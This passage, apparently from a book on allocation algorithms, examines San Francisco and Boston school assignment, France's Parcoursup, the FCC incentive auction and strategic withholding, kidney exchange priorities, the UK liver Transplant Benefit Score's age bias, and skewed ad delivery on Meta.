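| Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children in high-poverty schools | 29% | 11% | 11% |
| Black children in high-poverty schools | 26% | 9% | 20% |

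### From zones to neighborhood schools

In December 2020 the board approved zones with reserved seats. Its stated goals were diversity, proximity and predictability, but not choice. Zones were much more predictable than citywide choice with stronger priorities. For the average child, a lottery would decide admission at 9% of general programs under zones, compared with 40% under citywide choice. But Black children would lose the most choice. The share placed in one of their top three programs would fall from 94% to 57%, and they would remain much more concentrated in high-poverty schools than under citywide choice with stronger priorities. Families in the groups the district most wanted to help had said they worried about losing choice.

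The district never put the zones into effect. It had planned to start in 2024–25, but the pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed the plan, according to *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026). In 2026 the board dropped the zones and considered two plans that guaranteed each child a place at a neighborhood school. Option B would have also let families apply to other schools across the city. Option C would have limited those applications to citywide programs, such as language immersion, but extended the guarantee to families who missed the deadline.

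In a district survey of 2,725 families, 71% favored Option B and 48% favored Option C. Respondents could approve of both. The online survey was voluntary, so these figures may not represent the whole city. On October 13, 2026, the board voted 5–2 for Option C. A final vote on the details is due on April 13, 2027, and the new system would first apply to children starting in 2028–29.

Superintendent Maria Su defended the change by saying, "Families should not have to roll the dice" (KQED, *SFUSD Moves Closer to Neighborhood-Based Enrollment in Historic Vote*, 2026). Supporters on the board argued that choice rewards parents who have time to research schools and draws students away from struggling ones (Maxwell, *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, 2026). Parents at the same meeting warned that the plan could hurt lower-income families and residents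 of the city's southeast. In 2017–18, 87% of kindergartners in the Bayview, a southeastern neighborhood, attended school outside their ZIP code. One Bayview mother, whose two children took a bus to a sought-after school across the city, had told KQED that the old system caused anxiety but was much better than having no options.

The old lottery had frustrated parents who lived near popular schools but could not get their children into them. The new plan helps those parents, but it could make it harder for many others to avoid their local schools, as they did under the lottery. *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many parents expect to dislike the replacement more. The earlier simulations found that neighborhood assignment would not improve diversity, so integration may now depend on whether the district keeps its promise to invest in underserved schools.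 The paper on those simulations was published within weeks of the vote. Its abstract, reproduced in *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026), concludes that no policy was better than another on every goal.

The dispute in 2026 was therefore partly about authority. The board had the legal power to choose, and the district's survey form had told families only that their answers would help the board give direction. Coleman Advocates, a local group that campaigns for children, wanted town halls where families could say what they needed, instead of a survey about plans the district had already drawn up.

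### Boston's school start times

Boston withdrew a computed plan before it took effect. The city staggers its schools' start times so that one bus can serve several schools. In 2017 it asked three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, to help with bus routes and start times. Their program searched for schedules that balanced transport costs against other goals, such as letting teenagers sleep later and sending young children home before late afternoon. That December, the Boston School Committee unanimously approved a new start-time policy. The resulting schedule would have cut the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. from about three-quarters to less than a tenth.

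To make this possible, many elementary schools had to start earlier, some at around 7:15. Parents learned in December that their children's hours would change the following September, and many protested that they would have to rearrange their jobs and child care. The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the schedule about two weeks after its release and promised to consult families further.

Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then at MIT, argued that people should not blame the algorithm for doing what officials had asked. Ito also argued that the old schedule had favored wealthier, whiter families, who were prominent in the protests. If so, the protests are poor evidence that the new schedule was less fair overall. But parents could tell what a 7:15 start would do to their day without understanding the program. They objected to the result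 and to having so little say in it, and explaining the mathematics more clearly would have addressed neither complaint.

The district kept the bus routes that the same researchers had computed, which let it run 50 fewer buses and saved about $5 million a year. Boston families had not rejected computed plans in general. The new routes may have caused less anger because most families did not have to reorganize their day.

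### France abolishes a lottery

From 2009 to 2017, a national system called Admission Post-Bac (APB) matched French applicants with places in higher education, using the applicants' ranked choices. Anyone who passed the *baccalauréat*, the exam at the end of high school, had a legal right to enter a public university, and most ordinary degree courses could not select students by their grades. When one of these courses had more applicants than places, APB gave priority according to where applicants lived and how highly they had ranked the course, then broke any remaining ties by lottery. Because an applicant's ranking affected their priority, applicants had a reason to misreport their preferences, as under the Boston mechanism.

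Applicants to crowded courses such as sports science and psychology lost out. In 2016 a court in Bordeaux ruled in favor of a rejected applicant because no law provided for a lottery. The education ministry then authorized lotteries in an official circular, which France's highest administrative court annulled in December 2017. The national data protection authority also objected that year, because French law did not allow software alone to make such decisions about people and APB left no room for human judgment. These rulings concerned the ministry's authority. A high school students' association had sought an explanation by demanding APB's source code, and in 2016 the ministry gave it part of the code on paper.

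The government replaced APB with Parcoursup in 2018 and gave ending the lottery as one of its main reasons. Under a new law, universities could order applicants to crowded courses by their school records. Applicants with weaker records now lost out instead of unlucky ones, and students occupied university buildings to protest against selection. Applicants also no longer ranked their choices, so the system could not predict which offers they would accept, and others had to wait for them to decide. On the first day of offers, nearly half of about 810,000 applicants had no offer.

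The government published Parcoursup's national code, but that code only processes the rankings of applicants that universities supply. Many universities produced these rankings partly with formulas that the law let them keep secret. After a challenge by the student union UNEF, the Constitutional Council ruled in April 2020 that universities could keep their deliberations private, but had to publish the criteria they had used and how far they had relied on algorithms once admissions were over.

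Parliament's approval gave Parcoursup a firmer legal basis than APB's lottery had had, which answered a complaint about authority. But the reform created new complaints about explanation, because an applicant whom a university ranked 900th might not know why, whereas one who lost a lottery did.

### A plan that lasted in Boston

Four years before the dispute over start times, Boston had adopted another computed plan, which lasted. In 2012 the district proposed new school zones to reduce busing, but many parents disliked them because the boundaries would cut some neighborhoods off from good schools. Peng Shi, a doctoral student at MIT, attended the public meetings and suggested doing without zones. Under his *home-based plan*, each family receives its own list of schools, which includes those within a mile and enough of the nearest highly rated ones to guarantee some good options. The family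 ranks these schools, and deferred acceptance assigns the places.

An advisory committee that included parents compared the home-based plan with others and recommended it, and the School Committee adopted it in March 2013. Families first used it for the 2014–15 school year, and Boston was still using it a decade later. This is better evidence that the public tolerated the plan than that people liked it, but neither San Francisco's zones nor Boston's start times won even that much acceptance. The public debate came before the decision, and Shi designed the plan in response to what parents had said. The plan also let families keep some choice and took effect gradually as new children enrolled, so consultation may not be the only reason it lasted.

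San Francisco considered a similar approach but preferred zones, which officials thought would be easier to explain and update. Allman and colleagues report that the district also avoided using ratings of school quality because it feared families would crowd into the schools it labeled good.

In 2018 researchers led by a team at Northeastern University found that children were traveling shorter distances to school under Boston's plan, but that those in many Black neighborhoods had less access to high-quality schools than children elsewhere. The formula could guarantee that every family's list included good schools, but it could not guarantee enough seats at them.

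## The incentive auction of 2016–17: owners of several stations

By 2010 the FCC had little useful spectrum left to sell, while mobile carriers needed more of it for smartphones. Television stations held a large band of frequencies, although only about 10% of American households with a television still watched over the air. The FCC proposed to buy back some of the stations' licenses and sell the spectrum to carriers. Congress authorized the plan in 2012, and the *incentive auction* ran from March 2016 to March 2017. Its designers proved that bidding honestly was the best strategy for an owner with only one station to sell, but many owners had several.

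### Two linked auctions

Carriers need the same frequencies across a wide area, so a single station in the middle of the band could have blocked the plan or demanded an enormous price. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal (2017), who advised the FCC on the auction's design, explain in *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* how Congress avoided this. The 2012 law guaranteed each station its coverage area but not its channel. A station could refuse to sell, but the FCC could then *repack* it, or move it to another channel without its consent, and could buy out a different station to make room. Stations on different channels therefore had to compete to sell.

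The FCC began with a *clearing target*, the amount of spectrum it wanted to free. In the *reverse auction*, stations named the prices at which they would give up their licenses. In the *forward auction*, carriers bid for the spectrum this would free. If the carriers' bids did not cover the stations' prices and the FCC's expenses, the FCC lowered the target and resumed both auctions in a new stage. *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) gives the totals for the four stages.

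| Stage | Clearing target | Stations demanded | Carriers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

The auction freed 84 MHz, or 14 television channels. It raised $19.6 billion and paid stations $10.1 billion, and more than $7 billion of the difference went to the Treasury. Of 2,194 eligible stations, 145 went off the air and 30 moved to a less desirable band in return for a smaller payment.

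### A falling price for each station

The reverse auction was a clock auction in which prices fell. In each round, the FCC asked the owner of every station still in the auction a question such as "Would you sell your license for $1 million?" (the example in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, 2018). An owner who said no left the auction for good and kept her license without payment, and the FCC had to find her station a channel.

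Before lowering a station's price, the FCC checked whether the station could still fit into the remaining channels with the stations staying on the air. If the station could not fit, its price *froze*. Unless a later stage made more channels available, the station would give up its license at the last price its owner had accepted. As more owners left the auction, the channels filled up and more prices froze. The stage ended when every station had either left the auction or had its price frozen.

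Milgrom and Segal (2020), in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation*, call this format a *deferred-acceptance clock auction*, after the procedure that Boston adopted for its schools. Each time the FCC cuts a station's price, it permanently rejects the station's offer to sell at the old price, and it accepts no offer until the auction ends.

Each station's offer was a common base price, which started at 900 and fell, multiplied by the station's *broadcast volume*. The volume was proportional to the square root of the product of the population the station reached and the number of its interference constraints. Stations that reached more people, or were harder to find a channel for, therefore received higher offers. The largest volume was 1 million, which gave an opening offer of $900 million.

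### Fitting the remaining stations together

Nearby stations may interfere if they broadcast on the same channel or on adjacent ones. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal count about 2.7 million interference constraints on 2,993 American and Canadian stations. Finding channels for a set of stations resembles coloring a map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. The problem is NP-hard, so the FCC could not expect any program to solve every case quickly.

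The designers built a program called SATFC, which ran eight solvers at once. Each solver searched for a channel assignment that satisfied every constraint, such as "station A cannot use channel 20 if station B does." The team chose the solvers with an automated search for a combination that worked well on over a million repacking problems, taken from more than a hundred simulations the FCC had run to test the auction's design. In tests, SATFC solved over 96% of problems within the one minute the FCC allowed, compared with roughly 80% for the best existing solver. Milgrom and Segal cite more than 99% within two seconds.

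When SATFC ran out of time, the FCC froze the station's price. This could make the government overpay, but it gave the owner no reason to bid dishonestly. Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues later estimated in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* that using the best off-the-shelf solver instead could have raised the average cost by more than 20%.

A version of Vickrey's second-price rule would have been far harder to compute. It bases each station's price on the difference between two totals, both giving the greatest possible value of the stations left on the air, but under different conditions. With 2,000 stations, an error of 1% in either total would misprice a station by 20 times the average station's value. The clock auction needs only yes-or-no answers about whether stations fit.

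Milgrom and Segal report simulations with 202 stations around New York, few enough to compute Vickrey's prices exactly. The stations that the clock auction took off the air were worth on average 5% more than the least valuable set it could have taken. But the auction paid owners 24% less than Vickrey's rule would have.

### Why honest bidding was safe for one station

An owner bids honestly if she stays in until the price falls below what her station is worth to her. When every owner has one station to sell, the auction is obviously strategy-proof in Li's sense, for the same reason an ascending clock auction is. The owner needs to know only that her price can never rise and that she can leave whenever it falls, so she doesn't have to understand or trust the FCC's software.

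Milgrom and Segal's proof assumes that each bidder is *single-minded*, meaning that she owns one station and considers only one way of selling it. The real auction did not fully meet this condition even for owners of one station, because many could accept a smaller payment to move to a lower band. Leyton-Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this option removed the obvious best strategy. They also estimate that leaving out the lower bands could have raised the auction's cost by 20% to 30%.

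Joint ownership creates a different problem. Suppose stations A, B and C are worth 10, 30 and 50 to their owners and have equal broadcast volumes. Two channels remain, so the FCC must buy one station. The price starts at 90 and falls. If everyone bids honestly, C leaves the auction at 50 and B leaves at 30. Both channels are now full, so A's price freezes at 30, and its owner makes a profit of 20.

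Now suppose one person owns both A and B. She withholds B from the auction, so B takes one of the two channels at the start. When C leaves at 50, it takes the other channel, and A's price freezes at 50. Her profit on A rises from 20 to 40. Withholding B costs her nothing, because B would have stayed on the air anyway. A goes off the air in both cases, but the government pays 20 more for it.

Separate owners would have less reason to do this, because B's owner would get none of the extra money. Milgrom and Segal proved that the members of a group of single-station owners can't all gain by bidding dishonestly. But someone who owns both stations gains as long as the stations' combined profit rises.

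Withholding can pay even when it means giving up a profitable sale. Suppose only one channel remains, so the FCC must buy two of the three stations. If everyone bids honestly, C leaves at 50, and A and B both sell at that price. Their owner makes 40 on A and 20 on B, for a total of 60. If she withholds B, B immediately takes the only channel, and the prices for A and C freeze at the opening level of 90. She makes 80 on A alone. The government pays 180 instead of 100, and C goes off the air instead of the less valuable B.

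This example is a scaled-down version of one by Doraszelski and colleagues, who also give a general condition. Let *P* be the opening base price and *s* the base price at which the rival station would leave. With broadcast volumes *φ*(A) and *φ*(B), and *v*(B) for the value of station B, withholding B pays if

(*P* − *s*) × *φ*(A) > *s* × *φ*(B) − *v*(B).

The left side is the extra money for A (40 in the example), and the right side is the profit given up on B (20). An owner therefore has the strongest reason to withhold a station with a low broadcast volume while selling one with a high volume. Economists call such withholding *supply reduction*, the seller's counterpart of the demand reduction in earlier spectrum auctions.

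In principle, a broadcaster that owned several stations could influence its prices in the auction. In August 2016, after stations had demanded $86 billion in the first stage, an FCC spokesman said that broadcasters had no ability to influence their prices, according to New America's *Broadcasters Can't Control Incentive Prices* (2016). Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal noted the exception for owners of several stations in a footnote the following year.

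### Estimating the cost of withholding

Doraszelski and colleagues studied 1,670 eligible stations in the main television band. The stations belonged to 482 owners, and in 124 of 202 local markets at least one owner had more than one station. To estimate what withholding could have cost, they first needed to know what each station was worth to its owner.

They valued a commercial station at the price its business would fetch or the price of its license and tower alone, whichever was higher. The business value depended on cash flow, which was not public for individual stations. They had advertising revenue for most stations, but the industry's trade association published other income and costs only as averages and quartiles for groups of stations. They estimated each station's cash flow with a model fitted to those group figures, then multiplied it by a ratio based on past sales. The estimates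 averaged about $51 million per station. To allow for uncertainty, they drew 100 sets of values.

For each set, they simulated the auction with everyone bidding honestly. They then let anyone who owned several stations in the same market choose whether to bid honestly for each station or withhold it. Finding every equilibrium took more than 5 million simulated auctions for the 84 MHz target alone.

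| Clearing target | Payments with honest bidding | Payments with withholding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 MHz | $2.48 billion | $2.81 billion | 13.5% |
| 126 MHz | $15.77 billion | $22.46 billion | 42.4% |

Withholding raised payments more at the higher target because a few stations are worth far more than the rest. When the FCC has to buy many stations, the next one to set the price may be much more expensive. Owners of single stations gained almost as much in percentage terms as the owners who withheld. Owners withheld few stations to produce these increases, on average about 29 at the lower target and 39 at the higher one.

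In one simulation of the Philadelphia market at 126 MHz, the investment firm NRJ owned two stations, WTVE and the much less valuable WPHY-CD. Withholding WPHY-CD cost NRJ $40.6 million in profit on that station but raised its profit on WTVE by $51.8 million. NRJ gained a net $11 million, while the government's payments across the market rose by $539 million.

### The private equity firms

NRJ was one of three private equity firms that together bought 48 stations before the auction, for at least $380 million. Newspapers reported that the firms planned to resell the stations to the FCC at a profit, but they sold fewer than half of them in the auction.

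| Firm | Stations bought | Sold in the auction | Profit on these | Sold soon afterward | Loss on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 | 2 | $8.8 million | 7 | $19.4 million |
| NRJ | 15 | 7 | $527.2 million | 7 | $3.5 million |
| OTA | 23 | 10 | $402.0 million | 12 | $1.6 million |

Doraszelski and colleagues think this pattern fits withholding better than simple resale. In *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, a Microeconomic Insights summary for general readers, they add that OTA's 509% return would have been impossible without highly strategic bidding.

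Their own simulations give weaker support. In the simulations at 84 MHz, the three firms sell about 19 stations whether or not owners withhold, and they actually sold 19. OTA receives $51 million with honest bidding and $60 million with withholding. It actually received $441 million, so withholding in the model accounts for only a small part of that. NRJ and OTA owned 13 of the 20 stations whose withholding most often affected prices in the simulations, which is better evidence that the firms had chosen their stations strategically.

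Private equity firms also owned only 48 stations, or 4% of those belonging to owners with more than one station nationwide. Most of the joint ownership was much older and had nothing to do with the auction.

### What the simulations leave out

The simulations show what owners had reason to do, but not whether they did it. They assume that owners know the value of each other's stations and reach an equilibrium. They also leave out the carriers' bidding and the option of moving to a lower band.

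The model predicts payments of $2.8 billion at 84 MHz, far below the $10.1 billion the FCC paid, partly because it assumes that all 1,670 eligible stations took part, when only 898 did. With the actual participants, predicted payments rise to $4.8 billion, and withholding accounts for a smaller increase of 9.8%. If withholding raised payments in the real auction by 9.8% to 13.5%, it would have cost the government roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. The model cannot establish that figure, because even with the actual participants it predicts less than half of what the FCC paid.

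Some of the model's values for individual stations were also badly wrong. It valued KCBS, the CBS station in Los Angeles, at about $3.3 billion, but the owner stopped bidding at $205 million. According to the bids the FCC later released, independently owned commercial stations dropped out, on average, at prices close to their estimated values, which suggests that such errors partly cancel out.

Doraszelski and colleagues believe they understated the effect of withholding, because for computational reasons they let owners coordinate their stations only within a single market. When they also let NRJ withhold a station in nearby Harrisburg, payments in Philadelphia rose 6.3% at the lower target. They could not repeat this test nationwide.

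### Two possible repairs

Doraszelski and colleagues propose letting an owner withhold a station only if she also withholds all her stations with higher broadcast volumes. In the Philadelphia example, NRJ could not have kept WPHY-CD out of the auction while selling WTVE. In the simulations, the rule reduces the increase in payments from 13.5% to 3.9% at 84 MHz and from 42.4% to 4.6% at 126 MHz.

The FCC could have enforced this rule easily, because it published the volumes before the auction. But it could not have distinguished an owner who was withholding a small station from one who simply wanted to keep it. The rule might have stopped the second kind of owner from selling a larger station that she would gladly have sold. The economists also set aside the question of whether the rule would have been legal.

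The other remedy is to tolerate more interference. The FCC allowed repacking to reduce the population a station served by at most 0.5%. With a limit of 2% or 10%, more stations could have substituted for one another, so withholding any one of them would have mattered less. Simulations of Philadelphia confirmed this. But some viewers would have lost reception, and Congress had told the FCC to preserve stations' coverage.

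### The designers' reply

Milgrom and Segal argue that the auction's success depended on attracting hundreds of mostly small broadcasters, few of whom would hire expensive consultants. Most would plan to sell no more than one station in any market, and a simple rule made it easy for them to take part. Known mechanisms for bidders with several items to sell might have worked poorly on a problem this large.

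The simulations by Doraszelski and colleagues support this choice of priorities. Replacing full participation with actual participation raised predicted payments by nearly 70%, far more than withholding did. About 70% of the stations they studied had no sister station in the same market. But these results support the clock auction more than they support the decision to place no special limits on owners of several stations, because such limits could have left the rules for everyone else unchanged.

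Milgrom and Segal also say that the problem grew after the design was largely complete, as investors bought stations. That explains why the designers might have underestimated the effect of private equity firms, but not of joint ownership, which was older and more common. The FCC had welcomed outside investors because it thought they would be more willing to sell than owners who were sentimentally attached to their stations.

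The auction's critics and designers agree that it succeeded overall. Doraszelski and colleagues call it "a triumph of modern market design", and a commentary in Communications of the ACM praises it for moving spectrum to a better use through voluntary trades. In the simulations, withholding mostly raised the prices of stations that would have sold anyway, so it transferred money from taxpayers to station owners but had little effect on which stations left the air.

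Withholding probably did not greatly reduce the amount of spectrum freed either. At 108 MHz, stations demanded $40.3 billion and carriers offered $19.7 billion. Even if withholding had inflated the stations' demands by 42.4%, honest bidding would have lowered them only to about $28 billion, still more than the carriers offered.

Running the auction in stages may have added more to its cost than withholding did. In simulations that assume honest bidding, Leyton-Brown and colleagues found that starting with a high clearing target and working down raised the average cost by 4% to 50%, compared with starting at the final target.

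## Organ and ad allocation from 2018: choosing what to maximize

Some owners in the incentive auction had reason to game the rules. An allocation system can also disappoint people when nobody games it, because its objective determines who benefits. A liver patient may lose out because a program wrongly predicts how long she will live, because officials gave it an objective that doesn't match their own aim, or because she and the officials disagree about who should come first. Better data can correct the prediction, and officials can rewrite the objective, but the disagreement would remain.

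### Asking the public who should get a kidney

Committees usually set the weights that kidney exchanges use to choose among possible trades. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public instead. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person named four characteristics that a kidney policy ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The researchers kept the three that people most often said should count: age (80 responses for considering it, 10 against), behavior that affects health, such as diet and drug use (53 to 5), and general health apart from kidney disease (44 to 9).

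A new group of 289 people then saw every pairing of eight imaginary patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single kidney. The researchers turned the 8,092 choices into a score for each patient with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats each choice as a contest between two players. If patients *i* and *j* have scores *p*(*i*) and *p*(*j*), the model predicts that a respondent will pick *i* with probability *p*(*i*)/(*p*(*i*) + *p*(*j*)).

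| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
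| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The scores reflect how widely respondents agreed, not how strongly they felt. If 99 people out of 100 slightly preferred one patient to another, the preferred patient's score would be 99 times the other's. If the scores in the table were used as ordinary weights, one transplant for the top patient would count for more than four for patients like the second. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach that number.

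The researchers simulated five years of daily matching. The program matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores. Every type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but adding them made the program match the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom type. The scores almost entirely affected pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor, which are the hardest to match. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, the results barely changed, so the ranking mattered far more than the exact weights.

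When several solutions produce the same number of transplants, an exchange still has to choose one, and an ordinary solver does so for technical reasons unrelated to the patients. Committees' weights are often opaque, and a survey at least makes the reasons for a priority public. But a lottery would also avoid leaving the choice to the solver, without requiring anyone to rank patients.

The survey respondents' opinions are weak grounds for a priority. The respondents may not have represented the public, and nobody told them the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably helped put it at the top of the list. More people wanted to consider a patient's criminal record than wanted to exclude it (9 to 4), but the researchers left it out because few people had mentioned it, not on principle. Respondents also imagined a waiting list, whereas every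 patient in an exchange brings a donor whose kidney helps someone else.

Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should help set the weights. These groups could disagree about whether past drinking should count against a patient, and averaging their answers would hide the disagreement without resolving it.

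### The price of fairness

Breaking ties never reduces the number of transplants, but helping patients who are hard to match sometimes does. Sensitized patients, whose antibodies rule out many donors, wait about three times as long for an organ as others, according to *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017). An exchange that maximizes transplants can repeatedly pass over the same patients.

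The *price of fairness* is the share of transplants an exchange gives up by choosing a fairer solution. If *U* is the largest possible number of transplants and *F* is the number under the fairer solution, the price is (*U* − *F*)/*U*. Researchers have applied the measure to kidney exchange since 2014, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025).

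Suppose pairs *a*, *b* and *c* can form a three-way cycle, while a sensitized patient in pair *h* can trade only with *b*. The cycle produces three transplants. Trading *h* with *b* produces two, so the price of fairness is one-third. If the rest of the pool produces 97 transplants either way, the total falls from 100 to 99 and the price is 1%. An exchange can choose the two-way trade automatically by giving sensitized patients extra weight. If *h*'s transplant counts as *w* and the others count as 1, the exchange will choose that trade when *w* + 1 > 3, which means *w* > 2.

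Theory suggests the price of fairness is low in large pools. An early result put it at no more than 2/33, or about 6%. *Fairness-aware kidney exchange and kidney paired donation* (2025) finds that it is typically below 1% for realistic mixes of blood types. *Scalable Robust Kidney Exchange* (2018) reports that adding chains lowers the theoretical price further, eventually to zero. But the 2025 result assumes fewer than 40% of patients are highly sensitized. Real pools may not meet this condition, because easily matched patients leave quickly and hospitals keep some of them out.

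Knowing that few transplants would be lost also doesn't settle which patients should lose them. In the example, the patients in *a* and *c* lose their transplants so that the patient in *h* can have one. If an exchange has promised equal access but maximizes only the number of transplants, its objective is misspecified. If it openly aims to maximize transplants, a sensitized patient who objects is disputing its values, and more accurate predictions of which transplants will succeed would not resolve her objection.

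### Britain's liver score

Before 2018, donor livers in the UK went to transplant centers by region, and each center chose among its own patients according to need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. In March 2018 the health service began offering many livers to named patients across the country. The new system aims to gain more years of life from the available livers and to reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

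For most adults, the scheme uses a *Transplant Benefit Score*. When a liver becomes available, a program estimates each patient's survival over the next five years with that liver and without a transplant. The score is the first estimate minus the second, as NHS Blood and Transplant defines it, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

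The five-year limit can leave out most of what a younger patient would gain. In simplified form, if a patient would live *T* years with a transplant and *N* years without one, the score counts min(*T*, 5) − min(*N*, 5). Two imaginary patients illustrate the effect.

| | Years without a transplant | Years with one | Full gain | Gain counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 3 | 33 | 30 | 2 |
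| Patient aged 65 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 4 |

The older patient gets the liver, although the younger one would gain 18 more years from it. Both would live at least five years after a transplant, so the score depends only on how soon each would die without one.

Real patients show much the same pattern. Researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients whom Edinburgh's transplant unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Patients aged 25 to 49 were about as ill, by standard measures, as those aged 60 or over. But their predicted median survival without a transplant was 861 days, compared with 263 for the older group. Predicted median survival after a transplant was nearly the same, at 1,573 days for the younger group and 1,599 for the older one, out of a maximum of about 1,826. The median predicted benefit was almost twice as large for the older group.

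Narayanan and colleagues call this a mismatch between the *target*, which a model predicts, and the *construct*, which its designers care about. The developers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients.

The limit is a poor way to maximize years of life but a more reasonable way to prevent deaths on the waiting list, so whether it makes the objective wrong depends on which of the scheme's two aims comes first. If another suitable liver arrives within two years, giving the first one to the 65-year-old could save both patients. The argument weakens if patients with higher scores keep overtaking the 30-year-old. Waiting also does harm that a survival score leaves out, such as keeping a patient from working or starting a family for years.

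### Cancer, complaints and the health service's reply

The score also wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers had fitted separate models to the two groups, and the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could look sensible on its own, so the fault appeared only when someone compared predictions for the same patient with and without cancer. In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score.

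Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) criticized the score in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, a letter to *The Lancet*. Raj and colleagues replied that the score had reduced deaths on the waiting list. According to a reader's comment on the article by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues also argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, but not predicting that cancer itself prolongs life.

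In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had discovered the score by accident. Her doctors knew little about it and could not override it, and she had no right of appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, officials repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team, which let her see how her age affected her score.

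The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* found that younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60. Before 2018 the gap was about 40 days for patients aged 26 to 39, according to Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*. The health service told the BBC that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

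The service's own figures only partly support that reply. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025) counts the patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. They made up 10% to 11% of patients before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the periods since. Survival one year after a transplant did not change significantly. The Edinburgh researchers, who criticized the score, accepted that short-term deaths on the list had fallen and that death rates had become more equal across age groups. But the scheme also replaced regional allocation with national allocation, so the score may not explain all of the improvement.

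### Revising the score

The health service updated the score's estimates in October 2022, which corrected the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it stopped considering whether a patient was in the hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

A formal review followed, and in April 2025 patient charities asked the service to give more weight to years of life beyond the limit (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025). PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease typically diagnosed in people in their 20s or 30s. By September a draft of the review had recommended a different approach. According to PSC Support's *NLOS: Our Response to the Review* (2025), the draft proposed a score based on need, including quality of life, that would no longer use age without adjustment. It also called for an appeals process and a tool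 for calculating scores.

Both proposals would address the complaint about age, but they rest on different values. Counting more years favors patients who would gain the most life, who are often young. A score based on need favors those worst off now, even if a transplant would give them fewer extra years. Better survival data would make either score more accurate but could not show which one to use.

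In November 2025 the service was still studying how the review's recommendations would affect patients, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). On December 2, 2026, it announced a change for another organ, under which children would get much higher priority for adult donor hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) attributes the change to pressure from doctors and families over children's waits, which had been five times as long as adults'.

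### How neutral ads reach skewed audiences

Online advertisers can choose whom to target, but the platform decides which of those people see an ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali and colleagues, 2019) compared paired ads on Facebook to separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's targeting. It found that delivery could be skewed by race and gender even when the targeting included everyone. The ad's content and the advertiser's budget each contributed significantly to the skew.

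Facebook's owner, Meta, holds an auction each time it can show someone an ad. The ad with the highest *total value* wins, and Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score.

The *estimated action rate* is the predicted chance that this person will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Suppose a job ad has a bid of $10 per click and a quality score of 0.05, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. The ad's total value is 10 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.25 for a man and 0.15 for a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 0.20, the job ad reaches every man and no women. The result would be less extreme in practice because competition varies, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted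 clicks into a large difference in who sees the ad.

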